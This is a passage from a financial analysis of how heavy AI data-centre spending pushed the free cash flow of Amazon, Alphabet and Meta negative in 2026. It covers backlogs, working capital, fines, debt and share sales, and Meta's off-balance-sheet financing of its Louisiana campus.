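Now suppose it buys 50% more each year. It is short by 100, then 116, 140 and 176, and the deficit keeps growing even though each server is as profitable as before. With these figures, the servers produce spare cash overall only if purchases grow by less than about 25% a year. Amazon's capex grew by 65% in 2025 and would grow by 72% in 2026 on the current budget. The example ignores data centre buildings, which take longer to pay back, and Amazon's other businesses, which also bring in cash. Even so, it shows that Jassy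 could be right about the return on every server and Amazon could still have negative free cash flow for years. Jassy likewise writes in his letter that cash flow recovers once revenue grows faster than capex.

Jassy's evidence that customers will pay is fairly strong. AWS sales grew 39% in the third quarter, nearly twice the rate of a year before, and he forecasts growth above 40% in both 2027 and 2028. AWS's operating profit was $17.8 billion, up from $11.4 billion. Its backlog (contracted revenue not yet earned) rose from $364 billion in March to $496 billion in June and $578 billion in September. Jassy also said in July that customers had already reserved most of the capacity planned for 2027.

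But the backlog depends heavily on two customers. In MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Jassy says the $364 billion excluded a new Anthropic deal worth over $100 billion, so that deal probably accounts for most of the increase by June. His letter also mentions an OpenAI commitment of over $100 billion. If the September backlog includes both in full, the two AI developers make up more than a third of it. Jassy told analysts in April that the backlog was reasonably broad and did not depend on one or two customers, which is a fair description of the rest of it.

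Contracts also limit how much Amazon can recover if its costs rise. Jassy said that prices in a signed agreement hold for its whole term, and that only new agreements reflect new costs. Amazon therefore bears the risk of rising costs on capacity it has sold but not yet built. This risk matters because he blamed higher memory prices for the $20 billion Amazon added to its budget in July.

Jassy also points to the early years of AWS, when faster growth likewise meant more capex and less free cash flow. At a planning review in 2014, a senior Amazon leader asked, "Tell me again why we're doing this business?" AWS later became the company's main source of profit. Three years after its launch, AWS had annualised revenue of only $58 million, whereas its AI revenue was running at more than $15 billion a year three years into the AI boom, and at more than $25 billion by July.

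The story is good evidence that Amazon's managers have been right before when others doubted them, but it is less useful as a guide to cash flow. Amazon had free cash flow of about $1.9 billion in 2014, the year of the anecdote, so the company as a whole was still covering its investments. The revenue comparison also leaves out costs. AI revenue of $25 billion a year is 430 times as much as early AWS had, but Amazon's capex in the year to June was $169 billion. Jassy would reply that AI customers also buy a lot of ordinary computing and storage, so AI revenue alone understates the return. That is plausible, since AWS's total annualised revenue grew by about $45 billion in the same twelve months, but it is hard to say how much of the non-AI growth would have happened anyway.

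### The warehouse deficit of 2021 and 2022

Amazon has a more recent precedent, in which free cash flow actually went negative. During the pandemic it roughly doubled its network of warehouses and delivery stations in about two years. These are the figures from its annual accounts, in billions of dollars, with capex again after sale proceeds and incentives:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
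| Operating cash flow | 66.1 | 46.3 | 46.8 | 84.9 |
| Capex | 35.0 | 55.4 | 58.3 | 48.1 |
| Free cash flow | 31.0 | −9.1 | −11.6 | 36.8 |

The low point in 2022 was an outflow of $23.5 billion in the twelve months to June, just under 5% of Amazon's sales at the time. A year later, the twelve-month figure was positive again. The $42.4 billion outflow in the year to September 2026 is a similar share of sales, at just over 5%.

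In one respect Amazon is in better shape than it was in 2021. That year its spending rose, and its operating cash flow fell by 30% because online shopping slowed as the pandemic eased, leaving the company with more warehouse space and staff than it needed. In 2026 operating cash flow is growing by 29% a year, and AWS is short of capacity.

The 2023 recovery is a less encouraging precedent. Free cash flow improved by $48 billion that year. About $38 billion came from higher operating cash flow, as Amazon cut costs and growing sales filled the warehouse space it had built, and the other $10 billion from lower capex. Amazon could stop building because warehouses stay useful for decades. Data centre buildings last as long, but the servers inside them need replacing after five or six years, so Amazon would have to keep spending heavily just to maintain its current capacity.

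Amazon has no plans to cut back. If its operating cash flow keeps growing at 29%, it would reach about $184 billion in 2026 and $237 billion in 2027. With capex of $220 billion in both years, free cash flow would be about -$36 billion in 2026 and $17 billion in 2027. But raising capex by more than about 8% in 2027 would keep free cash flow negative, and Amazon has said the increase will be significant. AWS's faster growth could push operating cash flow above this estimate, but a second year of deficit still seems more likely than a recovery in 2027.

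### Investors' response

Investors did not seem to mind the first negative figure. On 30 July, Amazon reported that its twelve-month free cash flow had fallen below zero and raised its budget to $220 billion, above the $206.1 billion analysts had expected (S&P Global, 2026). The shares rose more than 9% in after-hours trading, which Gerut attributes to the growth of AWS.

On 29 October, Amazon reported even faster AWS growth and left its budget unchanged, but its shares fell. *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (Bishop, 2026) put the after-hours drop at more than 7%. D'Innocenzio wrote that investors were worried about how fast Amazon was burning cash and about its core operations.

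It is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to cash. ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026) gives earnings of $1.89 a share, below the $1.97 analysts expected, and sales slightly below forecast. Advertising revenue grew by 12%, down from 26% in the previous quarter, though part of the slowdown was probably because Prime Day had moved. Amazon's forecast for operating profit in the holiday quarter was also below analysts' estimates. Alphabet's shares had already plunged that day after its results.

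In July, by contrast, sales and operating profit had both beaten expectations. Jassy told analysts in October that Amazon could afford the plan and that AI would permanently increase the company's free cash flow.

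## Alphabet: the first negative quarters since its stock-market listing

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time since Google listed its shares in 2004. The deficit was $5.9 billion, and it grew to $9.1 billion in the third quarter. Free cash flow had been $10.1 billion in the first quarter, less than half the figure for the previous quarter.

These are the last five quarters in billions of dollars, from Alphabet's releases and filings:

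| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 48.4 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 39.1 | 42.3 |
| Capex | −24.0 | −27.9 | −35.7 | −44.9 | −51.4 |
| Free cash flow | 24.5 | 24.6 | 10.1 | −5.9 | −9.1 |

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operating cash flow was $42.290 billion and its capex was $51.355 billion, leaving free cash flow of −$9.065 billion. That was $33.5 billion lower than a year earlier. Capex rose by $27.4 billion, about four-fifths of the change, and operating cash flow fell by $6.1 billion.

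Capex rose because Alphabet was building data centres and filling them with servers. At the end of June, it had $122.8 billion of property and equipment that was not yet in use, and so not yet earning anything, up from $78.6 billion six months before, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). It also owed $29.1 billion for equipment and construction, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, so part of the third quarter's capex probably went on older bills.

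The fall in operating cash flow is more surprising, because operating income rose 30% in the same quarter.

### Chips, a fine and other drains on cash

Rijo traces the fall mainly to working capital, meaning the money a company has tied up in inventory, unpaid customer bills and advance payments, less what it owes to others. Changes in working capital used up $17.4 billion of cash in the third quarter of 2026, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier.

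The table lists the main uses of cash in the quarter. All but capex come out of operating cash flow.

| Use of cash, third quarter of 2026 | Billions of dollars | Likely to recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | 51.4 | Yes, and rising |
| Growth in "other assets" | 7.8 | Unclear |
| European Union fine | 5.2 | No, but other fines are pending |
| Growth in unpaid customer bills | 3.9 | Yes, while sales grow quickly |
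| Net income tax payments | 3.7 | Partly a matter of timing |
| Growth in inventory | 3.2 | Probably, while chip sales grow |

The inventory is mostly Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Google uses them and rents them out through its cloud business, and it now also sells complete TPU systems to other companies. The cost of a TPU installed in Google's own data centre is capex, while the cost of one built for sale is recorded as inventory and reduces operating cash flow. Free cash flow falls by the same amount either way, but a system built for sale doesn't affect profit until Google sells it.

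Suppose Google pays 60 to build a system in one quarter and sells it for 100 in the next. In the first quarter, its operating cash flow is −60 and its profit is zero. In the second, it collects 100 and records a profit of 40, but if it also pays 120 to build two more systems, its operating cash flow is −20. As long as production keeps growing this fast, a profitable chip business can keep using up cash.

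Alphabet's inventory, some of which is Pixel phones and other devices, grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. The increase used $11.0 billion of cash. Managers said on the July earnings call that only a small part of TPU sales would count as revenue in 2026 and much more would in 2027, according to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Much of the current inventory should therefore turn into cash next year, although Google will have to build more if it wants sales to keep growing.

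The European Commission imposed the fine, originally €4.3 billion, in July 2018 over Google's contracts with makers of Android phones. A court later reduced it to €4.1 billion. Google lost its last appeal in July 2026 and paid $5.2 billion that month, including interest. Alphabet had charged the fine against profit in earlier years, so the payment reduced its cash but not its third-quarter profit.

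The Android fine was a one-time payment, but Google may have to pay other fines. Alphabet had set aside $17.4 billion for fines and settlements at the end of June, which left about $12 billion after the Android payment. The remainder probably includes a €3.0 billion fine over advertising technology, which Google is appealing and has covered with bank guarantees instead of cash. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports another $1.0 billion charge in the third quarter for two fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which Google has also appealed.

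"Other assets" took more cash than either the fine or the chips, using $7.8 billion in the third quarter and $10.0 billion in the first half. Most of the first-half increase seems to have been in long-term assets, which would fit advance payments to suppliers under multi-year contracts. If that guess is right, Alphabet is spending many billions more on its AI expansion than its capex figures show, and the payments could continue as it signs new contracts.

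The comparison with 2025 also makes the fall in operating cash flow look somewhat worse than it was. A US tax law passed in July 2025 let companies deduct research and equipment costs sooner, and Alphabet (2025) included the effects in its operating cash flow for the third quarter of that year. Operating cash flow for the first nine months of 2026 was still 13% higher than a year earlier.

The fine and the inventory build-up account for most of Alphabet's $9.1 billion deficit in the third quarter, which would otherwise have been about $0.6 billion. They explain much less of the fall from the previous year. With both added back, free cash flow for the first nine months of 2026 would be $11.4 billion, compared with $48.7 billion in the same months of 2025. Capex rose by $68.4 billion between those periods, more than enough to explain the whole decline.

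### Cloud growth, search and the paper loss

Demand for Google's computing capacity was very strong. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, after growing 82% in the second. The division's operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Cloud accounted for about three-fifths of Alphabet's revenue growth over the year.

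Search advertising was weaker, with growth slowing from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, when analysts had expected 15% (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). In the third quarter, paid clicks rose 8% and the average price per click 4%, which together give about 12%. Over the first nine months, clicks had grown 11% and prices the same 4%, so the slowdown came from slower growth in clicks.

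Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. If so, paid clicks probably grew more slowly than searches, which would fit the fear that AI answers give people what they want before they reach an advertisement. The evidence is weak, though, because Alphabet's count of paid clicks also covers Gmail, Maps and its app store, and a search can be valuable to Google without producing a click that day.

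Search matters for free cash flow because advertising still earns most of the money that pays for the data centres. These are the operating incomes of Alphabet's two main divisions in 2026, in billions of dollars:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services (search, YouTube and other consumer products) | 40.6 | 39.5 | 39.2 |
| Google Cloud | 6.6 | 8.8 | 11.1 |

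Cloud's quarterly profit grew by $4.5 billion over this period, while that of Google Services shrank by $1.4 billion and quarterly capex grew by $15.7 billion. Cloud's growth more than made up for the decline at Google Services but fell far short of covering the increase in capex.

Net income fell by 24% to $26.5 billion, mainly because Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shares in other companies, having gained $10.7 billion on them a year earlier. Data centres contributed little to the fall. Like the much larger gains in the second quarter, most of the loss on shares was unrealised and did not affect free cash flow.

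Alphabet could later raise cash by selling SpaceX shares. At the end of June, it held $94.1 billion of them, all under temporary restrictions on selling, with those on $14.1 billion lasting into the third quarter of 2027. The proceeds would help pay for data centres, but Alphabet would report them under investing activities, so they would not change free cash flow.

### The share price

Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on 29 October, the day after the company published these results. Estimates during the day put the loss of market value at $480 billion to $511 billion (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow*, 2026).

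Free cash flow was one of several disappointments. The table compares the results with analysts' forecasts, in billions of dollars, using figures from 凤凰网's *Alphabet财报* (2026).

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 128.2 | 127.6 |
| Search revenue | 65.0 | 63.4 |
| Cloud revenue | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| Operating income | 43.2 | 40.6 |
| Capex | 55.1 | 51.4 |
| Free cash flow | −2.7 | −9.1 |

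Analysts had already expected a deficit, and Alphabet spent $3.7 billion less on capex than they forecast. Free cash flow was still $6.4 billion below forecast, so operating cash flow must have been about $10 billion below. This figure is approximate because the two forecasts may come from different groups of analysts. The shortfall therefore came from working capital and earnings, and some of it was temporary. Alphabet had even disclosed the payment of the fine in July.

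A $6.4 billion shortfall cannot by itself justify a fall of around $500 billion in market value. Investors would have to take the shortfall as a sign that later years would be worse than they had expected.

The earnings shortfall could explain more of the fall. *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* (정, 2026) reports that Alphabet earned $2.67 a share, leaving out the paper losses, compared with a forecast of $3.02. That is a miss of 11.6%. If investors had expected earnings to stay 11.6% below their forecasts and had valued the shares at the same multiple of earnings, the price would have fallen by 11.6%. Operating income missed by only 6%, which on the same reasoning would explain about half of the fall. Investors don't usually treat one bad quarter as permanent, so weaker earnings may explain less of the fall than these figures suggest.

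Commentators disagreed about why Alphabet's stock fell. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told clients that Cloud had performed well and "The problem is everything else", meaning mainly search. The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026) also put search first and mentioned "AI cash burn" below the headline. Luke Lango, an independent analyst, thought investors were punishing Alphabet for paying for AI with shareholders' money instead of its own cash.

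Lango's explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because Alphabet had announced its largest share sale in June and its free cash flow had already turned negative in the second quarter. Amazon's shares had risen in July despite its negative free cash flow. Cash flow probably explains less than half of Alphabet's fall. But it made the results from Alphabet's search business more worrying, because a company already spending more than it brings in is less able to absorb a slowdown in its main business.

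### Shares and bonds

Alphabet bought back no shares in the first nine months of 2026, after spending $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 alone. It also began selling new shares, and in June raised $20.5 billion from a public offering of ordinary shares and $10.0 billion from the investment group Berkshire Hathaway. A further $19.0 billion came from preferred shares, which pay a 6.25% dividend and later convert into ordinary shares.

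These sales come to about $49.5 billion. Gerut's figure of $84.8 billion raised in June is much higher, apparently because it includes a programme that lets Alphabet sell up to $40 billion of shares gradually on the market, mainly to pay taxes on employees' share awards. Alphabet had sold nothing under that programme by the end of June. It sold $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter, probably through the programme.

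Alphabet also borrowed in six currencies during the first half of the year:

| Currency | Amount issued | Average interest rate | Average maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | $20.0 billion | 4.80% | 15 years |
| Sterling | £5.5 billion | 5.31% | 31 years |
| Swiss franc | CHF 3.1 billion | 1.06% | 10 years |
| Euro | €9.0 billion | 3.90% | 13 years |
| Canadian dollar | C$8.5 billion | 4.35% | 15 years |
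| Yen | ¥576.5 billion | 2.65% | 8 years |

One of the sterling bonds is not due until 2126. Borrowing in several currencies gives a company access to more lenders, and Alphabet also uses some of its foreign debt to offset exchange-rate risk on its overseas subsidiaries. Alphabet issued another $28.7 billion of debt in the third quarter.

Alphabet's interest expense is still small compared with its cash flow. Long-term debt more than doubled in the first half, from $46.5 billion to $98.2 billion, and interest expense in the second quarter was $1.3 billion, five times as much as a year earlier. That interest was about 3% of the quarter's operating cash flow.

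Alphabet raised far more than it needed to cover its negative free cash flow. Its cash flow statement for the first half shows where the money went:

| January to June 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Free cash flow | +4.3 |
| New debt, less repayments | +51.0 |
| New ordinary and preferred shares | +49.6 |
| Sales of stakes in subsidiaries | +3.8 |
| Acquisitions | −33.7 |
| Stakes in private companies, less sales | −20.4 |
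| Payments related to staff share awards | −12.1 |
| Traded securities, less sales | −9.8 |
| Dividends | −5.2 |
| Other | −2.2 |
| Increase in cash | 25.2 |

The largest acquisition was Wiz, a cloud security company that cost $29.5 billion. Alphabet also bought Intersect, a renewable energy developer, for $5.9 billion. In total, it spent $54 billion on acquisitions and stakes in private companies, more than it raised from new debt. Free cash flow excludes both these purchases and borrowing, so the positive $4.3 billion for the half-year gives little indication of how much outside money Alphabet was using.

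At the end of June, Alphabet had $242.5 billion in cash and short-term investments. About $80 billion was restricted SpaceX stock, but the rest was still well above the company's long-term debt. Alphabet was raising money before it needed it, apparently because of its spending plans.

### The fourth quarter and $1.08 trillion of commitments

Alphabet has budgeted $195 billion to $205 billion for capex in 2026. That leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the fourth quarter, 23% to 42% more than it spent in the third.

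If operating cash flow grows by 13% from a year earlier in the fourth quarter, as it did over the first nine months, it will reach about $59 billion. Free cash flow would then be between −$4 billion and −$14 billion for the quarter, and between −$9 billion and −$19 billion for the year. In May, analysts had predicted a surplus for the year. Selling much of the TPU inventory before the end of the year would reduce the shortfall, but Alphabet's managers expect most of those sales to come later.

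Gerut reports that Alphabet's capex is expected to rise to $300 billion in 2027. On the same assumption about the fourth quarter, operating cash flow would have to grow by about 61% that year to match it.

Alphabet has signed contracts for much of its future spending. The company's October filing shows $1.08 trillion of commitments, according to Rijo. Of this, $924.4 billion is for purchases, mostly chips and other equipment, but also energy and the rights to show videos. Another $130.5 billion is for data centre and energy leases that have not started. The remaining $25 billion or so is probably rent on existing leases, which came to $24.3 billion at the end of June.

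Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by almost $500 billion in three months, to $811.0 billion at the end of June, according to 华尔街见闻's *谷歌未来支出承诺飙升至8110亿美元*. Alphabet lists these commitments separately from its capex budget, but adding the two together would count many purchases twice, because the payment for a promised server becomes part of capex when the supplier delivers it. Payments for components of TPUs that Alphabet plans to sell go into inventory instead.

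About $201 billion of the June total was short-term, roughly as much as Alphabet's capex budget for 2026. Alphabet expects to complete most of its supply contracts by the end of 2030, although some energy contracts run until 2054. If the remaining $610 billion all fell due between mid-2027 and the end of 2030, it would average about $174 billion a year, compared with Alphabet's operating cash flow of $180 billion over the latest twelve months.

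This makes it harder for Alphabet to restore its free cash flow by cutting spending. It could delay new projects, but it would still have to pay for equipment it has promised to buy, unless suppliers agreed to change the contracts.

Alphabet also has a backlog of contracts with its own customers, which stood at $567.7 billion in September and was probably nearly all for Google Cloud. In June it expected to earn just over half of its backlog within two years. The backlog is about half the size of the commitments, but the two need not match, since Google also uses the equipment for search, YouTube and its own AI models. One contract in the backlog, worth $16.8 billion, is with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

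The $1.08 trillion does not seem to include another $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, up from $51.4 billion in June. Under the data centre guarantees, Alphabet must cover payments if a tenant defaults, and can then take over the lease or find another tenant. Alphabet may never have to pay, but tenants are most likely to default if demand for AI computing falls. It could then have trouble filling the space while its own cloud revenue was also weakening.

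## Meta: data centres paid for by advertising

Amazon and Google can rent out the computing capacity they build, and their customers' contracts are some evidence that the investment will be profitable. Meta had no cloud business when its AI spending began, so it had to earn a return through more advertising revenue or new products. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

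In spring 2026 an analyst pressed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the returns on its AI spending. According to the Financial Times, he acknowledged that there was no "very precise plan" for how quickly each product would grow from month to month.

On an earnings call in October 2025, Zuckerberg said that other companies were asking Meta for computing capacity and that it could sell some if it built too much. A year later, any such sales were still small. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue from Meta's apps at $64.2 billion, so the apps earned only $1.1 billion from sources other than advertising, including WhatsApp's fees for business messages and users' subscriptions. Even if all $1.1 billion had come from selling computing capacity, it would have equalled 3% of the quarter's capex.

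### What AI does for advertising

AI can raise Meta's advertising revenue in two ways. Better recommendations keep people in the apps longer, so Meta can show them more advertisements. Better targeting makes each advertisement more likely to lead to a sale, so advertisers will pay more. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that Meta showed 10% more advertisements in the third quarter than a year earlier, at an average price 14% higher. Together, these increases imply advertising revenue growth of about 25%.

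Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this growth came from AI. Meta can test a new system on some of its users and compare them with the rest, but outsiders see only the total, which also depends on the economy and on what competitors do. Revenue had grown by the same 26% in the third quarter of 2025, when Meta's capex was little more than half as large, so the extra spending has not made revenue grow faster so far. However, 26% is harder to achieve on a larger base, and some of the data centres Meta is paying for have not opened yet.

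Higher costs also used up most of the new revenue. Revenue rose by $13.4 billion from a year earlier, while costs, excluding a large legal charge, rose by $11.0 billion. On that basis, operating income rose 11% to $22.9 billion, according to Xinhua. In January, Meta expected most of the year's growth in costs to come from infrastructure, including payments to other companies for cloud computing. Those payments reduce operating cash flow and aren't counted as capex, so Meta's capex understates its spending on computing.

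### From $14 billion to a deficit

The table shows Meta's last five quarters in billions of dollars. Capex includes principal payments on finance leases, as Meta counts it.

| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 30.0 | 36.2 | 32.2 | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| Capex | −19.4 | −22.1 | about −20 | −31.1 | −34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | 14.1 | about 12 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

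Most of the fall came in the second quarter of 2026, when capex jumped by more than half in three months. Axios' *Meta's free cash flow sinks* notes that this left free cash flow at $784 million, the lowest since the third quarter of 2022, when Meta was spending heavily on virtual reality. Some of the weakness may have been temporary, because the quarter's expenses included $2.4 billion of legal charges and $1.2 billion of severance pay (Fortune, 2026). But even if Meta paid both in full by the end of June, free cash flow without them would have been about $4.4 billion, roughly half the figure of a year earlier.

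Meta's free cash flow was −$2.12 billion in the third quarter, with operating cash flow of $32.79 billion and capex of $34.91 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). A year earlier, free cash flow was $10.62 billion (Meta, 2025). Between the two quarters, capex rose by $15.5 billion and operating cash flow by $2.8 billion. If capex had stayed the same, free cash flow would have risen to $13.4 billion.

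Operating cash flow grew by only 9%, much less than revenue. Had it kept pace, Meta would have had a surplus of about $3 billion instead of a small deficit, but capex would still have caused free cash flow to fall.

The fourth quarter will probably be worse. Meta spent about $86 billion on capex in the first nine months, and its budget for the year is $135 billion to $145 billion. That leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the last three months, at least 40% more than in the third quarter. If operating cash flow grows 9% to 26% from a year earlier, Meta will have a free cash flow deficit of $3 billion to $20 billion for the quarter. Free cash flow for all of 2026 could then be between about −$9 billion and $7 billion.

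### The legal charges were mostly unpaid

Meta's operating income fell 37% in the third quarter, mainly because of a $9.9 billion charge for an August agreement with 52 attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, blamed "billions in legal payments" for the lower profit margin, but Meta had paid little, if any, of the money. The charge reduced profit before the payments reduced cash, as with Alphabet's European Union fine.

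Meta (2026) announced in August that it would pay the settlement in annual instalments over ten years. The settlement still needed a court's approval, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The quarter ended five weeks after Meta's announcement.

The agreement's terms put a limit on how much Meta could have paid by then. They appear in Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*:

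| Part of the settlement | Amount | When Meta pays |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to the states | About $12.7 billion | Yearly over ten years |
| Further payments to the states | About $5.3 billion | Only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay matching sums |
| Privacy claims | About $500 million | Date not given |
| States' legal costs | $75 million | Date not given |

If the instalments are equal, each is about $1.3 billion. Even if Meta paid the first one, all of the privacy money and all of the legal costs before the end of September, those payments would total $1.8 billion, and free cash flow without them would still have been about −$0.3 billion. The settlement therefore explains at most about a seventh of the $12.7 billion fall from a year earlier, and probably almost none of it.

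The charge is smaller than the $12.7 billion Meta owes the states, probably because payments due years from now are worth less today. Ten equal yearly payments totalling $12.7 billion are worth about $9.8 billion today at an interest rate of 5%. Meta may also have recorded some of the cost in the second quarter.

A second case could take more of Meta's cash, and sooner. On 21 October a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion for violations connected to the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, plus 15% annual interest, or about $3.75 billion a year. Meta plans to appeal and has set aside an undisclosed amount. Rijo notes that Meta may have to post a bond or other collateral during the appeal. The order came after the third quarter ended, so it did not affect that quarter's cash flow.

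### How the Louisiana deal works

Meta's capex also excludes most of the cost of the Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, one of its largest projects. In October 2025 Meta arranged for outside investors to pay for the campus through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own and finance a single project.

1. Meta put the land and the unfinished buildings into a joint venture. Funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. They expected to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and on power, cooling and network connections. This excludes the servers.
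2. Beignet Investor, the vehicle that holds Blue Owl's stake, borrowed about $27 billion by selling bonds to the asset manager PIMCO and other investors. The bonds pay 6.58% interest and mature in 2049. Meta received about $3 billion in cash from the venture.
3. Meta manages the construction and will rent the whole campus once it is ready. The first leases run for four years, and Meta can then renew them or leave. The rent for those four years is the $12.3 billion that Moody's reported, or about $3.1 billion a year.
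4. Meta guaranteed the campus's value for its first 16 years of operation. If it leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta has to pay the difference, up to a cap that starts at about $28 billion.

Meta gave the guarantee because four years of rent would not repay the bonds. Interest on $27.3 billion at 6.58% is about $1.8 billion in the first year. Even if all the rent left after interest went towards repaying the debt, about $22 billion would still be outstanding when Meta could first leave. Without the guarantee, bond investors would have been taking a large risk on the value of very specialised buildings in rural Louisiana, so Meta took on most of that risk.

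For example, if Meta left when the guaranteed value was $25 billion and the campus would sell for only $10 billion, Meta would owe the $15 billion difference. Meta would owe nothing if the campus would sell for $25 billion or more.

| Outcome | Who loses |
|---|---|
| Meta has too much capacity but renews | Meta, which pays rent for space it doesn't need |
| Meta leaves and the campus has kept its value | Nobody loses much, if the owners find a new tenant |
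| Meta leaves and the campus has lost value | Meta, up to the cap; beyond that, the venture's owners and then the bondholders |
| Meta leaves after the guarantee ends | The venture's owners, then any bondholders still owed money |
| Meta itself cannot pay | The venture's owners and the bondholders |

Meta would also bear any loss on the servers it puts inside, whoever owns the buildings.

Under US accounting rules, a company must include such a vehicle on its balance sheet if it directs the activities that matter most to the vehicle's performance and takes a large share of its gains or losses. Meta concluded that it does not direct those activities, so it left the venture's debt off its balance sheet. That conclusion is debatable, since Meta is managing the construction and will be the only tenant.

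### For and against these deals

The main benefit to Meta is paying for the campus as it uses it. If Meta had built Hyperion alone, the whole cost would have counted as capex before the campus was finished. Blue Owl's 80% of the cost, spread evenly over four years, comes to about $1.35 billion a quarter. Adding that to Meta's capex would have turned its small surplus in the second quarter of 2026 into a deficit. However, the rent will reduce Meta's operating cash flow after the campus opens.

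Meta also has more flexibility than an owner would. AI hardware changes quickly, and a campus designed in 2025 may not suit the chips of 2033. If another company wants the buildings then, Meta can leave without paying anything under the guarantee. The bond investors get a steady income for more than twenty years, which suits pension funds and insurers.

But the deal costs Meta more than ordinary borrowing. Beignet's interest rate was about one percentage point higher than Meta paid on its own long-term bonds that month, which adds roughly $270 million a year on the whole debt. The right to leave would also be worth least if demand for AI computing collapsed, which is when Meta would most want to use it. Other companies would have spare data centres too, so Hyperion's value would fall and Meta would have to make up the difference.

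The Financial Times reported in May that technology companies had moved tens of billions of dollars of data centre projects off their balance sheets in this way, and that such structures can obscure who is ultimately responsible if demand disappoints. Oracle uses similar ones. Meta discloses its own liability in the notes to its accounts, but the usual measures of debt exclude it. At the end of June 2026, Meta had $83.7 billion of long-term debt, and adding the $28 billion guarantee would increase it by a third. That probably overstates the expected cost, since Meta may well renew the leases. Leaving out the leases entirely would understate the cost by more, because Meta has already promised to pay $12.3 billion in rent.

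### Buybacks, debt and job cuts

Meta also freed up cash by pausing share buybacks, on which it had spent $26.3 billion in 2025. It bought back $3.2 billion of its shares in the third quarter of that year and none in the following three quarters, its longest pause since buybacks began in 2017.

Meta also took on $55 billion of new debt in the six months to early May 2026, according to the Financial Times. That was about two-thirds of its long-term debt at the end of June.

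Cutting jobs saved much less. Meta laid off about 8,000 people in May, around a tenth of its staff. If each had cost $400,000 a year in pay and benefits, Meta would save $3.2 billion a year, less than a tenth of its capex in the third quarter alone. Meta is also moving money to AI from Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, which it expects to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027.

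Meta is not close to running out of money. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, puts its cash and marketable securities at more than $82 billion. Of the roughly $8 billion decline since June, the free cash flow deficit explains $2.1 billion, dividends about $1.3 billion, and taxes on employees' share awards perhaps $4 billion, if they matched the previous quarter's. At that rate, the money would last about ten quarters without new borrowing, but capex is about to rise sharply.

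Meta has also promised to spend far more than it holds. Rijo reports $454.5 billion of commitments that Meta cannot cancel, mostly for AI infrastructure. That is about three and a half times its operating cash flow over the latest twelve months.

Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading after third-quarter revenue beat forecasts, but by the end of the next day they were down 7%. Phillips attributed the fall to worries about spending, noting that Meta had raised the lower end of its capex budget and given no figure for 2027. There was other bad news on the day of the results, when the New Mexico penalty and a plan to issue new shares also became public.

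### Shares without votes

The plan for new shares is the clearest sign of how much money Meta may want. In May 2026, managers showed the board three scenarios in which Meta would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars from investors or lenders over the next several years, possibly starting that autumn. According to EconoTimes, Meta might need the money but had not committed to raising it.

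If Meta ran the third-quarter deficit every quarter for four years, the total would be $34 billion, far less than the $200 billion need in the scenarios. Reaching $200 billion would take an average deficit of $50 billion a year. The scenarios must therefore have assumed much higher capex than in 2026, or large payments that free cash flow leaves out, such as acquisitions.

Selling that many ordinary shares would weaken Zuckerberg's control. He has about 60.6% of the votes, mostly through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told a committee of independent directors he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power. After eight months and 33 meetings, they agreed on a new class of shares with no votes.

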